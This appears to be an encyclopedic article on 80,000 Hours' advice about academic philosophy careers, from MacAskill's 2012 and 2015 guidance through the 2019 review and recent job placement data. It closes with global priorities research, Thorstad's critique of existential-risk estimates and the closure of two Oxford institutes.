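# 80,000 Hours on academic philosophy careers, and the openings in AI-related philosophy

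## 80,000 Hours' first advice on philosophy careers, 2012 to 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in London that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice based on that research. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Benjamin Todd founded it in Oxford in 2011. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as they can with their money and time. Philosophers started much of that movement, and 80,000 Hours considers some philosophical research extremely valuable, but since 2015 it has advised most people against a career in academic philosophy.

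Todd described the founding on 80,000 Hours' podcast in June 2022. As an Oxford student he heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that some charities do perhaps a thousand times as much good per pound as others. That argument had led Ord and others to launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, in 2009. Todd thought that if charities differ so much, careers presumably do too. MacAskill was planning a talk on the same idea, so they gave one together in February 2011, to 20 or 25 people. By Todd's count, about six of the listeners changed careers. A few of them joined MacAskill that summer to start High Impact Careers, which was renamed 80,000 Hours in the autumn. MacAskill's half of the talk argued for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Todd's half covered research, government and advocacy, and he says nobody remembered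 it. Outsiders noticed the people who went into banking in order to donate, and the London Review of Books was still remarking on them in 2015, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*.

80,000 Hours judges a job partly by what it leads to, and uses the term *career capital* for the skills, connections and credentials that a job or degree gives a person for later work. *Personal fit* is how well a person is likely to do in a particular career. In *What should you look for in a job?*, 80,000 Hours treats personal fit roughly as a multiplier, so someone who is twice as good at a role has twice the impact in it. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In his earliest advice to philosophers, MacAskill explained why such risks might outrank every other cause.

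### The academic path

According to *Philosophy academia*, the current version of 80,000 Hours' advice on the field, a successful philosopher commonly spends 5 to 7 years on a PhD, 2 to 3 years in postdocs or other short-term posts, and 5 to 9 years in a tenure-track post, which leads to a permanent position if the holder passes a review. That adds up to 12 to 19 years, so someone who starts at 22 gets a permanent job between the ages of 34 and 41. Each stage usually means a different university, often in another part of the world. In Britain, the PhD typically takes only 3 to 4 years, but universities expect a master's degree first.

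Academic philosophers do research, teaching and administration, in proportions that depend heavily on the employer. They may spend more than half their time on research at a prestigious research university, but less than a fifth at a teaching-oriented one, so someone who wants a philosophy job for the research may end up doing very little of it. The research is mostly solitary and slow. A paper often takes a year to write, and then six months to a few years to be published after submission.

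### Two methods for choosing a question

MacAskill's 2012 advice was about what people who had already chosen philosophy should work on. He set out the first part in *How to be a High Impact Philosopher*, published in May on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford institute for practical ethics. He advised philosophers to list the issues that might conceivably be the most important moral problem of the day, then find the moral questions that their ranking depends on. They should then work out which of those questions their own extra research time is most likely to advance in a way that would change what people do, and work on that one.

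He offered four candidate problems, and attached moral questions to each:

| Problem | MacAskill's figure | Questions that would move it up or down the list |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 18 million deaths a year from poverty-related causes | None peculiar to it |
| Abortion | 42 million a year | When a fetus becomes a person; how to value merely possible people; whether preventing wrongs comes before relieving natural suffering |
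| Animal suffering | 50 billion land animals killed for food each year | The moral status of animals, and how to compare wellbeing across species; possible people; preventing wrongs |
| Human extinction | More than ten trillion future people | How to value future and possible people; how to act on tiny probabilities of enormous value |

A further question bears on all four: what to do while unsure of the answers to the others.

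MacAskill's figure of ten trillion future people assumes that humanity stays at its current numbers for as long as an average mammal species lasts. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If possible people count as much as living ones, its expected value (the size of the benefit times its probability) is ten trillion divided by a million, or ten million lives, which is more than half of a year's deaths from poverty. If only people alive now count, the same project is worth about 7,000 lives, since the world then held some seven billion people. The two results differ by a factor of more than a thousand only because they answer a philosophical question differently, which is why MacAskill thought that research in ethics could be so practical.

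The third step is harder to apply to this example. Research time has diminishing returns, and MacAskill advised against working on when a fetus becomes a person because hundreds of good thinkers had already done so. He listed moral uncertainty, comparisons of wellbeing between species, and the priority of preventing wrongs as comparatively neglected. He did not say which group the value of future people belonged to, so a student would have had to judge that alone. Answering that question might not settle much by itself, because anyone who refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge values will reject the figure of ten million lives however much future people matter. One commenter, who had chosen a dissertation topic in roughly MacAskill's way, doubted that the method led to poverty, abortion or animals, because philosophers had already written so much about each.

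In September 2012 MacAskill added a second method in 80,000 Hours' *How to be a high impact philosopher, part II*. It starts from the decisions that commit the most resources in a person's life. He singled out decisions about how to use one's money and working time, since an American with a bachelor's degree could expect to earn $2.1 million over a lifetime and a career takes more than 80,000 hours. As in the first method, the philosopher then finds the moral questions that bear on those decisions and chooses the one where more research would help most.

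Some of the questions he found this way had received surprisingly little attention. He knew of only one academic article on whether to give money now or invest it and give later. He knew of no thorough philosophical treatment of *replaceability*, the fact that if one person turns down a job, somebody else will often take it. He also knew of none on compensation. If one doctor leaves a health service, for example, the others drop their least important tasks to cover the gap, so an extra doctor adds much less than the average doctor does. He then followed his own advice and published *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013). In July 2015, 80,000 Hours played down replaceability in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, but stood by it as an argument for earning to give.

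MacAskill also guessed that philosophers had neglected career choice because it is hard to write about how one should spend one's time when the conclusion might be to stop being a philosopher.

### The 2015 profile

By 2015 that was more or less his conclusion. 80,000 Hours published a profile of the philosophy PhD, one of its career reviews (written assessments of a single career path), and MacAskill summarised it that June in 80,000 Hours' *I want to make a difference. Should I become a philosopher?*

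According to Daily Nous's *If You Want to Do Good, Should You Get a Philosophy PhD?*, the profile used four criteria: role impact (how far a career enables someone to help others), career capital, personal fit and job satisfaction. The scheme was still fairly new. According to 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework*, the first version, from July 2013, compared careers in the abstract and had only role impact and career capital; the staff added personal fit when they began applying the scheme to individual decisions.

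Philosophy did well on role impact. MacAskill credited Peter Singer with helping to start the animal welfare movement, and Nick Bostrom with spurring concern about existential risks, especially from AI. His main argument, though, was that few people work on open questions whose answers could show that the world has its priorities badly wrong, such as whether animals have a moral status like ours or whether creating happy people is morally important. He granted that anyone's chance of being the next Locke is tiny, but argued that it has to be multiplied by the impact of succeeding, as in politics or entrepreneurship.

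The trouble lay with the profession. Far more people finish philosophy PhDs than there are academic jobs for them. Philosophy attracts very able students, to judge by their scores on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, so the competition is fierce. And the degree takes years while doing little for any other career. 80,000 Hours concluded that a PhD was unlikely to be the best choice for "the vast majority" of those considering one. It recommended the path only to people who had explored and rejected other careers and had also got into one of twelve programmes: Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, MIT, NYU, Oxford, Pittsburgh, Princeton, Rutgers, Stanford, UCLA and Yale. It put the chance of a tenure-track or equivalent post, for someone entering one of the twelve, at about 60%. (The 2019 rewrite has much lower odds, for the narrower goal of a career in research.)

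To make the list, 80,000 Hours multiplied each programme's mean score in the Philosophical Gourmet Report by the probability of getting a tenure-track or equivalent job. The report is a survey in which philosophers rate the staff of graduate departments, and the probabilities came from placement data that the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings had collected. The Gourmet score stood in for the quality of the job, so the product is a kind of expected value. For example, a hypothetical department that scored 4.8 and placed half its graduates would get 2.4, and would rank below one that scored 4.0 and placed 65%, which would get 2.6.

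The method produced a different list from the Philosophical Gourmet Report's. In the 2014 column of the report's *Overall Rankings*, Michigan was fourth in the United States and the University of Southern California joint eighth, but neither made the list of twelve, which did include MIT, ranked joint thirteenth. 80,000 Hours added two programmes by hand. It added Oxford, which Jennings' data did not cover, because it felt sure Oxford belonged there, and Pittsburgh because of its record of placing young philosophers in highly ranked departments.

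Multiplying the two numbers was sensible, because reputation is a poor guide to the odds of getting any permanent job. The Philosophical Gourmet Report's *What the Rankings Mean* states that the report's ratings correlate "fairly well" with placement in continuing positions. Jennings tested this in a guest post, Daily Nous' *Philosophy Graduate Programs*, and found that ratings from 2006 to 2008 correlated strongly with jobs in departments that the Gourmet Report itself rates, but only weakly with permanent jobs overall.

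The 60% is less certain. 80,000 Hours called the data patchy and said it was not convinced they were reliable. The estimate is also for people who *enter* a programme, while placement rates normally describe people who finish. According to *Report on the APA 2013 Graduate Guide*, a Philosophy News summary of the American Philosophical Association's guide, 17% of students left without the degree. At that rate, placing 60% of entrants would mean placing 72% of graduates, not far below the 79% at San Diego, the guide's best programme. If the 60% instead described graduates, an entrant's chance was nearer 50%.

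Anyone content with any tenure-track job also had decent odds at programmes outside the twelve. The average programme in the guide placed 43% in tenure-track posts. In Jennings' figures for 2011 to 2014, 28 programmes placed more than 50%. One was the University of Oregon, whose philosophy department announced the result in *UO Department of Philosophy Recognized for Outstanding Job Placement*.

### Objections and replies

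MacAskill asked for comments through Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, and got them. The site's own post raised a problem with his view that a very few philosophers produce most of the good. Those few work within a larger community of philosophers, which would shrink greatly if people took his advice. MacAskill did not say in the thread how large that community has to be. His view of the job market suggests a partial reply, which is that while PhDs far outnumber jobs, one person's decision not to apply leaves no job empty. That reply doesn't hold if thousands of people follow the advice. The same reasoning also weakens the case for a successful applicant's choice, since somebody else would have filled the job.

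Daily Nous also pointed out that Bostrom had attended none of the twelve programmes, and that Singer, who had studied at Oxford, seems to have chosen philosophy because he enjoyed arguing about big questions in the pub. Two cases prove little about the odds, but they do show a gap in the profile's reasoning. If nearly all the value comes from a handful of exceptional people, readers needed an estimate of the chance of becoming one of them, rather than of getting an ordinary tenure-track job, and the profile didn't give one.

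Other readers rejected the premise. Sean doubted that people should choose careers by trying to do the most good, or that anyone should advise them to. A graduate student who had been an activist cited Susan Wolf's essay on moral saints, which is about how much of a good life a wholly moral person would miss. Adam Omelianchuk, who had spent ten years in a desk job before graduate school, reckoned that eight years of philosophy would mean spending a tenth of a long life on exactly what he wanted. MacAskill didn't reply to these objections either. They are weaker than they might seem, because his summary was for people who had already said they wanted to make a difference, and Omelianchuk could accept all its numbers and still enrol.

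The angriest complaint was about privilege. A commenter called Grumble found it patronising for people from elite institutions to tell others to try philosophy only if they could get into one, when many had not been lucky enough early in life to have the chance. Grumble was answering MacAskill's question about which parts were annoying and which patronising, but MacAskill did not reply. An unfair job market would not make the advice wrong as a forecast, but the Oregon and San Diego figures give Grumble some support, because the odds of getting a job did not justify a cut-off as strict as twelve famous institutions. MacAskill accepted a separate complaint that the profile ignored philosophy outside the English-speaking world, and explained that most of the audience was in Britain, North America and Australasia.

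MacAskill responded most fully to criticism of what he had said about the harm philosophers do. His summary had originally said that Marx "helped give rise to" Communism and that Nietzsche "heavily influenced" National Socialism. Readers protested that the Soviets built a state Marx would not have recognised, that Nietzsche despised nationalists and antisemites, and that Nietzsche's sister had twisted his work. Jon Cogburn disagreed about Nietzsche, arguing that the Nazis could use what he wrote on democracy, equality and violence without misreading him. MacAskill called his wording a mistake and softened it. But he maintained that philosophers who want influence have to consider the risk that others will corrupt their ideas, so it makes no difference whether the Nazis read Nietzsche correctly. He also maintained that nobody should demand strong evidence for philosophy's harms while accepting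 weak evidence for its benefits. This second point is fair, but it also weakens his own argument for philosophy's importance. If Marx's part in Communism is doubtful, so is Locke's in the American constitution, which MacAskill had listed as a reason to think that philosophy matters.

In *Should I do a Philosophy PhD?* (Chappell, 2015), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell found the profile generally accurate but objected to one score, the middling mark for job satisfaction, because for those who get a permanent post it is "the best job in the world". A reply under the post was evidently by MacAskill, who agreed about tenured jobs but explained that the score was an average over all the positions someone should expect to hold, including insecure ones in places they would not have chosen. That is reasonable up to a point, but the profile already gave philosophy the lowest possible mark for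 ease of competition, so marking down job satisfaction for insecurity counts part of the same risk twice. 80,000 Hours warns against such double counting in its notes on the framework.

Chappell also thought the profile underrated teaching. A lecturer who presents Singer's arguments about poverty as a challenge to how students live, rather than as a puzzle, may lead some of them to start giving, and any ethics lecturer can do that without being a star researcher. MacAskill was unsure. He knew of no philosopher who had had a very large impact through teaching, and even Singer, he wrote, had brought far more people to effective altruism through his books than through his courses.

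## The 2019 career review: odds, costs and tests of fit

In August 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced the profile with a career review, *Philosophy academia*. Arden Koehler, then a philosophy PhD student at New York University, rewrote MacAskill's text using desk research, advice from supervisors, conventional wisdom in the field and personal experience. Six current and former philosophy graduate students checked the result. 80,000 Hours rates the career "sometimes recommended", which means it recommends philosophy to people who are better suited to it than to the other careers it recommends. It also calls the review a "shallow investigation". The data and much of the text still date from 2019, and the placement figures cover people who finished their PhDs between 2012 and 2016.

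Koehler kept MacAskill's conclusion that most people considering a philosophy PhD should do something else. The odds of a research career are poor, the training is worth little outside philosophy, and the profession rewards originality more than usefulness.

### The odds of a research career

In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours estimated the chance that someone who applies to a top programme will go on to do useful philosophical research, rather than the chance of getting a tenure-track job, which it had estimated in 2015. The new estimate is closer to what readers of the first profile needed, though research can be useful and still achieve far less than Singer's or Bostrom's.

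The estimate has four steps. The third step takes its figures from Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project co-directed by Jennings that tracks the careers of philosophy PhDs.

| Step | Probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a top programme | 7% | Admission rates of 4–5% at Yale, about 6% at Michigan and 8% at UCLA |
| Finishing the PhD | 75% | Incomplete records from a few top programmes |
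| Getting a permanent post at a university that grants philosophy PhDs | Nearly 30% | APDA data, adjusted for postdocs that lead to permanent jobs |
| Staying in the profession and doing useful research | 75% | A guess |

The second and third steps together give 22%. The whole product, 0.07 × 0.22 × 0.75, is about 1.2%. 80,000 Hours raises this to "1-2%" because some people do very successful research after training or while working at other universities.

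80,000 Hours puts the chance for someone already admitted at just over 20%, but its own figures, without the admission step, give 0.22 × 0.75, or about 16.5%. It probably left out the last step, which allows for people who burn out or spend a career on the wrong question, since the chance of getting the post alone is 22%. The adjustment for other universities could also explain the difference. About a quarter of graduates from top programmes, or 19% of entrants, take jobs at universities that don't grant PhDs, and if one in five of them did useful research, the total would come to just over 20%. But 80,000 Hours mentions this adjustment only for applicants.

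The 16.5% matters more to a decision than the 1.2%, because somebody with poor odds of admission loses little by applying, while accepting an offer commits most people to five years or more.

Both figures are much lower than the 60% of 2015, partly because the 60%, as Daily Nous quoted it, was the chance of any tenure-track or equivalent post. It included jobs at colleges where philosophers mostly teach, which the 22% leaves out. If all the jobs at universities without PhD programmes are permanent, the 2019 figures imply that about 55% of graduates from top programmes get a permanent post, which is 41% of entrants. So about half of the fall from 60% to 22% comes from counting fewer jobs. The rest may come from the old confusion between entrants and graduates, since 55% of graduates is close to 60%.

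Some departments place many graduates in permanent posts but few or none at research-focused universities. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy PhD Program Rankings*, which summarises APDA's 2017 report, the University of Virginia placed 76% of its 2012–2016 graduates in permanent posts, but none at a university with a philosophy PhD programme. The figures were 68% and 59% for Berkeley, and 60% and 20% for Michigan. 80,000 Hours counts both Berkeley and Michigan as top programmes, but with the other steps unchanged, an entrant's chance of a useful research career would be about 33% at Berkeley's rate and 11% at Michigan's. Of the 133 institutions in the data, 90 placed fewer than 10% of their graduates at research-focused universities, including 41 that placed none there.

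### Placement since 2019

The overall job market has changed little since Koehler wrote. APDA found 36% of its 2012–2016 graduates in permanent academic jobs. Daily Nous' *New Placement Data* (2024) gives 41% for the decade to 2023, but that group had had longer to find work. A fairer comparison is the 33% figure for people who graduated between 2019 and 2023. The latest update, *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* (Jennings 2026), gives 34% for the most recent graduates, compared with 30% for the equivalent group in APDA's 2022 report. The share of all graduates in nonacademic jobs has meanwhile risen from 12% to 17%.

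These figures may be slightly too high. APDA is missing some of the 2024 graduates, and a reader of the 2017 report complained that it mostly left out programmes without placement pages, which probably have bad records. Jennings replied that the database held about 90% of American graduates. Even if none of the missing people had found a permanent job, the 36% figure would fall only to about 32%.

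None of this tests the share of graduates from *top* programmes who get permanent *research* posts, which the 2019 estimate depends on. The closest evidence is in Zhao's *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs*, which analyses APDA's records for people who graduated in 2015 or later. APDA has job records for 1,552 graduates from departments in the Philosophical Gourmet Report's top 20. Of these, 623 (40%) hold tenure-track or equivalent posts, but only 146 (9%) hold one in a department that the Gourmet Report ranks in its top 50. The share in research posts is probably between the two, because many unranked departments grant PhDs and many tenure-track jobs leave little time for research. If those rates replace the 30% in the 2019 calculation, an entrant's chance of a useful research career is between 5% and 23%. The corrected figure of 16.5% is therefore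 plausible, but the newer data can't confirm it.

Applicant counts for individual jobs make the competition look fiercer than any of these numbers do. *How Many People Applied for Academic Philosophy Jobs in 2024?* (Lassiter 2025) surveyed the heads of 229 search committees and got 72 replies, with an average of 137.5 applicants per job. Its rough estimate of the average for all jobs is 125 to 150, which could be off because universities with PhD programmes supplied about half of the replies but only a third of the advertisements. The highest totals, 628 and 638, were for a postdoc and a tenure-track post at research universities, while a one-year sabbatical replacement drew seven applicants.

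An applicant's chance of finding work is much better than one in 137, since the same people apply for many jobs. If everyone applied for 50 jobs, an average of 137.5 applications per job would mean fewer than three people for each job. Placement rates are therefore a better guide to an applicant's chances than the number of applications per job.

Students may be able to improve their odds a little through their area of specialisation (AOS), the research field that a job advertisement asks for. In Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, Jennings reports that among people who graduated between 2021 and 2026, the 1,125 who worked in value theory (mainly ethics and political philosophy) or on the history and traditions of philosophy were more likely to have permanent posts than the 864 in metaphysics, epistemology, language, mind, science, logic and mathematics. Daily Nous had reported much the same pattern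 in 2024. Much of the research that 80,000 Hours favours is in ethics, so this is good news for people who follow its advice on topics, though less so for those drawn to its questions about decision theory or consciousness.

### What the PhD costs

80,000 Hours thinks a philosophy PhD has some value outside academia. A PhD from a strong department teaches clear writing and reasoning, and it shows employers that the graduate is able and persistent. But much of the training is specific to academic philosophy, and the credential and contacts are much less valuable outside it. The main drawback is giving up whatever else the same person could have done. As of 2019, 80,000 Hours put pay at $19,000 to $35,000 a year for PhD students, $30,000 to $60,000 for postdocs and $42,000 to $95,000 for new tenure-track professors. It also considered whether studying philosophy might help people choose better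 problems to work on, but thought they could get much of that benefit by reading philosophy alongside another job.

Leaving academia does not seem to make people unhappy at work. In APDA's 2025 survey, Zhao found no significant difference in job satisfaction between non-academics and academics, even when counting only permanent academics. This is some evidence against Chappell's view that a permanent philosophy post is the best job in the world. But the sample included only 91 non-academics, and people who left philosophy on bad terms may be less likely to answer a survey about it. Academics in temporary jobs were clearly less satisfied than those in permanent ones, as MacAskill had assumed when he rated the career lower for its insecurity.

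The objection about incentives applies even to people who get the job they want. Philosophers advance by publishing rigorous papers that defend novel claims, preferably on subjects their colleagues find challenging. They get less credit for defending a conventional view, supporting someone else's work or applying an existing idea, although 80,000 Hours thinks these are often more valuable to society. Writing for the public is also risky, because it takes time away from research and can make a philosopher look less serious, at least until it succeeds.

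80,000 Hours advises people who already have a PhD, or are partway through one, to move towards more important questions if they can. If the move would derail their careers, it suggests they may do better to wait for tenure. Someone who started at 22 would then be at least 34 before beginning the work that was meant to be the reason for the degree. Some incentives favour working on important questions before tenure. Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which determines much of the public funding for university research, based 25% of its assessment on social impact when Koehler was writing. Topics in ethics and political philosophy can also be both useful and good for getting hired.

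Koehler left the field and is now web programme director at 80,000 Hours. Koehler misses philosophy but describes it as "theoretical by design", and wanted to go beyond thinking about ethics and improve the world.

### Tests of fit

80,000 Hours recommends academic philosophy only to people who have tested their ability and found that they are an especially good fit. The two tests it proposes are getting into one of the top 15 PhD programmes and writing a high-quality research paper before graduate school. It advises most people who pass to pursue philosophy only after exploring and rejecting other careers.

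The 15 programmes are the 12 from 2015 plus Michigan, the University of Southern California and Toronto. This time 80,000 Hours took them from the Gourmet Report's ratings of academic staff, without multiplying by placement rates. It admitted that ordering the list by placement at research universities would remove Michigan, Southern California, Columbia, Stanford, UCLA and Toronto, and add Sydney, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, among others.

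The 15 programs have since done well at placing graduates in permanent jobs of any kind. In Jennings's 2026 figures, Southern California ranks first overall, with 39 of its 54 graduates from the past decade (72%) in permanent jobs, and 14 of the 15 programs beat the overall rate of 40%. The exception is Oxford, one of the two programs that 80,000 Hours had added to the 2015 list by hand.

One advantage of using admission as a test of ability is that experienced philosophers do the judging, but admission may also measure things that have little to do with ability. Zhao found that people from better-off families were significantly more likely to have graduated from prestigious programmes, though family background had no direct effect on whether they then found academic work. This gives some support to Grumble's complaint about privilege. A famous department's name alone may also help its graduates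 get hired. Lassiter recalled a well-known philosopher saying that the first cut was to keep only applicants from the Gourmet Report's top ten. Mike Titelbaum replied that his own department, which had just received more than 600 applications for one job, had not done this.

As a test of fit, 80,000 Hours suggests turning a thesis or term paper into a polished article of 4,000 to 10,000 words and asking professors, especially recently tenured ones, for their honest opinion. It is a good sign if they think a respected journal might one day publish the article.

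That is a high bar for an undergraduate. LaCroix (2026), in *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, reports that the median PhD student in APDA's 2025 survey had published no articles. The median was one at graduation and four by the first permanent post. A potentially publishable paper is less than a published one, but a student who can write it before starting a PhD is well ahead of the usual schedule.

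The two tests overlap, because the writing sample matters most in a PhD application and most people would submit this same paper. The paper is still worth attempting first. 80,000 Hours suggests that graduates who are unsure spend a year writing such a paper in their free time, and treat it as a warning if they find the work very unpleasant or unreasonably hard.

### Trying other careers first

80,000 Hours argues for exploring first because a move from philosophy to another career is hard to reverse, while a move into philosophy is not. Hiring committees look for recent publications and see a "stale" PhD, whose holder has been working elsewhere, as a bad sign. PhD admissions committees don't generally hold a few years of other work against an applicant. 80,000 Hours advises people who may come back to ask for letters of recommendation before they leave university, while their professors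 still remember them well.

On 80,000 Hours' timeline, someone who waits until 25 to begin the PhD, instead of starting at 22, would start a tenure-track job at about 32 to 35 and get tenure between the ages of 37 and 44. But finding out whether another career suits them better is worth the three-year delay, because five in six entrants to top programmes will not have the research career they came for.

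A good master's degree can help a student get into a better PhD programme, but it can cost from $15,000 to $70,000. Students on a funded PhD can usually leave after two years with a master's, but philosophers consider it improper to enrol with that plan.

80,000 Hours suggests work in public policy for people with strong verbal skills. For those who did well in mathematics at school, it suggests retraining in economics or machine learning, usually by teaching themselves mathematics and then taking a master's. In 2019 these two paths were among its most recommended, because they bear on major global problems and offer good fallback jobs. It similarly advises undergraduates to combine philosophy with a quantitative subject if they can, since it is easier to move into philosophy later than out of it.

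### Research nonprofits and teaching

The claim that a philosophy PhD transfers poorly is weakest for research nonprofits, particularly those in effective altruism. Their staff have to compare very different ways of doing good. Training in philosophy of mind is relevant to judging which animals are sentient, and training in population ethics is relevant to deciding how much future generations matter. Finishing a dissertation also shows that someone can work on a hard question for years with little supervision. 80,000 Hours itself names three AI safety groups with projects that draw on philosophy: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and AI Impacts.

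Few people who leave academia end up in such places. According to Jennings, the largest group of nonacademic jobs is in education, including university administration and school teaching, followed by technology and consultancy. A philosopher whom a nonprofit hires might also have been just as useful there after a shorter degree than a PhD and several years of relevant work.

Teaching is a bigger omission from the estimate, which counts a permanent job at a teaching college as a failure. Counting those jobs as successes would raise an entrant's chance of getting a worthwhile post from 22% to about 41%. 80,000 Hours accepts that lecturers may have a significant impact through the ideas they choose to teach, but warns that the best students will often come across those ideas elsewhere.

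Even with a large discount for that, the effect could be considerable. Suppose a lecturer teaches 100 students a year for 30 years, and one in 500, or six people in all, moves to a much more useful career afterwards. If half would have done so anyway, the lecturer has still redirected three careers. Another philosopher would have filled the post, but might well have taught something else. However, the one-in-500 figure is invented, and the whole case depends on it.

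Teaching doesn't require a PhD either. In the 2015 discussion at Daily Nous, a former philosophy graduate student called E described moving from university teaching to a high school. E thought the school offered a better chance of affecting people's lives, because a teacher there sees more students and spends more time with them.

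## Research that might justify a philosophy PhD, 2019 to 2026

80,000 Hours makes an exception to its advice against philosophy because it thinks answering a few philosophical questions could change how people spend a great deal of money and time. In 2019 it was most enthusiastic about *global priorities research*, the study, mainly in philosophy and economics, of which problems matter most and how to decide between them. It also recommended work on how to make AI beneficial. Since then, much of the work on global priorities has moved outside universities. AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and what would follow, has become a small field.

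### Global priorities research

The 2019 questions included how to weigh helping people against helping animals, whether the present is an unusually pivotal time, and the merits of *longtermism*, the idea that a decision's effect on the long-term future matters most. 80,000 Hours also wanted philosophers to work out what people should do when they are unsure which moral view is correct, and whether expected value is the right way to judge a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

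A practical choice can depend entirely on an unresolved moral question. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) gives the example of the discount rate, the percentage by which a government marks down a benefit for each year of delay. Suppose a government can save either 200 people now or 1,000 people in 200 years. It should save the 1,000 if future lives count in full, but at a discount rate of 2% a year, the 1,000 count for only about 19 lives today, and it should save the 200.

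An official who thinks the two views equally likely to be right has to combine them. Averaging the two values gives about 510 lives, which favours the future project. Averaging the two discount rates gives 1%, which makes the 1,000 future lives count for about 137 and favours the present project. So even an official who knew every fact about both projects would need a theory of moral uncertainty to choose between them.

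The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018, with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its founding director. Vivalt writes in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that Greaves built a community of philosophers and economists interested in the institute's research questions. The institute also employed psychologists, held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers.

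Its philosophers wrote the agenda in November 2024. They chose topics much as MacAskill had advised in 2012, looking for questions that priorities depend on and that other people might not answer well. The agenda covers the long-term future, which kinds of mind matter morally, the largest risks and opportunities from AI, and general problems such as infinite value and risk aversion. The philosophers disagreed about which areas were most promising and did not advocate any one view.

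### The value of preventing extinction

David Thorstad became a critic of longtermism while working at the institute. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that his three-year postdoc required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He admired effective altruists' work on poverty and global health, but thought the turn to longtermism had shifted the movement towards causes with less evidence behind them.

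*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If Earth has a population of one billion for the next billion years, and each person lives for a century, there will be ten million billion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad objected that humanity has to survive every one of those centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. A reduction that looks tiny over the whole period therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

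Thorstad then applied the point to a $250 billion programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered, which would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of ten billion for the next million years. But other things could also end humanity. If the total risk of extinction is *r* per century and never falls, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, which is five centuries at 20% and a hundred at 1%. Thorstad also argued for counting only the reduction in this century's risk, because people alive today have little control over the risk in later centuries.

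These are the results for the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk:

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original model | $0.13 to $5 |
| Total risk stays at 1% a century, and the programme affects only this century | $13 to $50 |
| Total risk stays at 20% a century, and the programme affects only this century | $250 to $1,000 |
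| Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities | About $100 |

Someone who expects the risk to stay at 20% should therefore prefer malaria nets, while someone who expects 1% might fund the programme. On the two lower estimates of biological risk, the nets are the better choice in both cases. Removing any one danger is worth less in a more dangerous world, because something else would probably end humanity soon anyway.

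In a comment on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord pointed out that a programme to prevent extinction this century doesn't itself have to make later centuries safe, as long as there is some chance that they will be. If humanity has a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, which has survived for about 500 million years, this alone adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, adds a reason why risk might fall. Superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once, and a friendly superintelligence might remove other dangers.

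Ord's reply undermines the assumption that risk stays high forever, because nobody can be nearly certain that it will. But the reply makes most of the programme's value depend on an unlikely outcome, and Ord suggested that a better criticism would target the use of expected value in such cases. Whether to spend the $250 billion then depends partly on how to treat small chances of vast benefits, one of the questions 80,000 Hours wanted philosophers to answer.

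### After the Oxford institutes closed

80,000 Hours said in 2019 that Oxford was the best university for global priorities research, and advised PhD students elsewhere to visit. Oxford then had two institutes working on such questions, but both have since closed.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and its researchers helped start the study of existential risk and AI governance. By the institute's account, it faced growing "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its account does not include the Faculty's reasons.

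A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the Global Priorities Institute was probably the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. The institute closed 15 months later, at the end of July 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had recommended two grants to it totalling £2,395,000, on top of support in February 2023. The institute gave no reason on its closing page, so it is unclear whether money or the university had anything to do with the closure.

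80,000 Hours' career review *Research into global priorities* described building the field within academia as "a vital goal" and predicted that more academic centres would open. The page now carries a warning that it is out of date, partly because some of the organisations it features have closed.

The warning directs readers to 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi published in April 2026. Macrostrategy is a loose name for research on big-picture questions about humanity's future, increasingly about how to prepare for advanced AI. Qureshi estimates that probably only dozens of people do it full-time with a focus on AI, and guesses that academia is not usually the best place for it. Employers often care little about credentials, and only researchers who want an academic post need a PhD. For those researchers, a philosophy PhD may be the easiest way in, because philosophy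 departments are fairly flexible about topics. Students still have to find a supervisor who will help with unusual ideas.

Qureshi's clearest example of such an employer is Forethought. According to its launch announcement (*Forethought*), the group began in mid-2024 and grew out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which had offered scholarships to students in the field. Two wealthy donors funded it until about March 2026, and it was looking for another $1–2 million. MacAskill, previously an associate professor at Oxford, is now a senior research fellow at Forethought. The group compares its style to the Future of Humanity Institute's, and its staff come from computer science, history, economics, physics and mathematics as well as philosophy.

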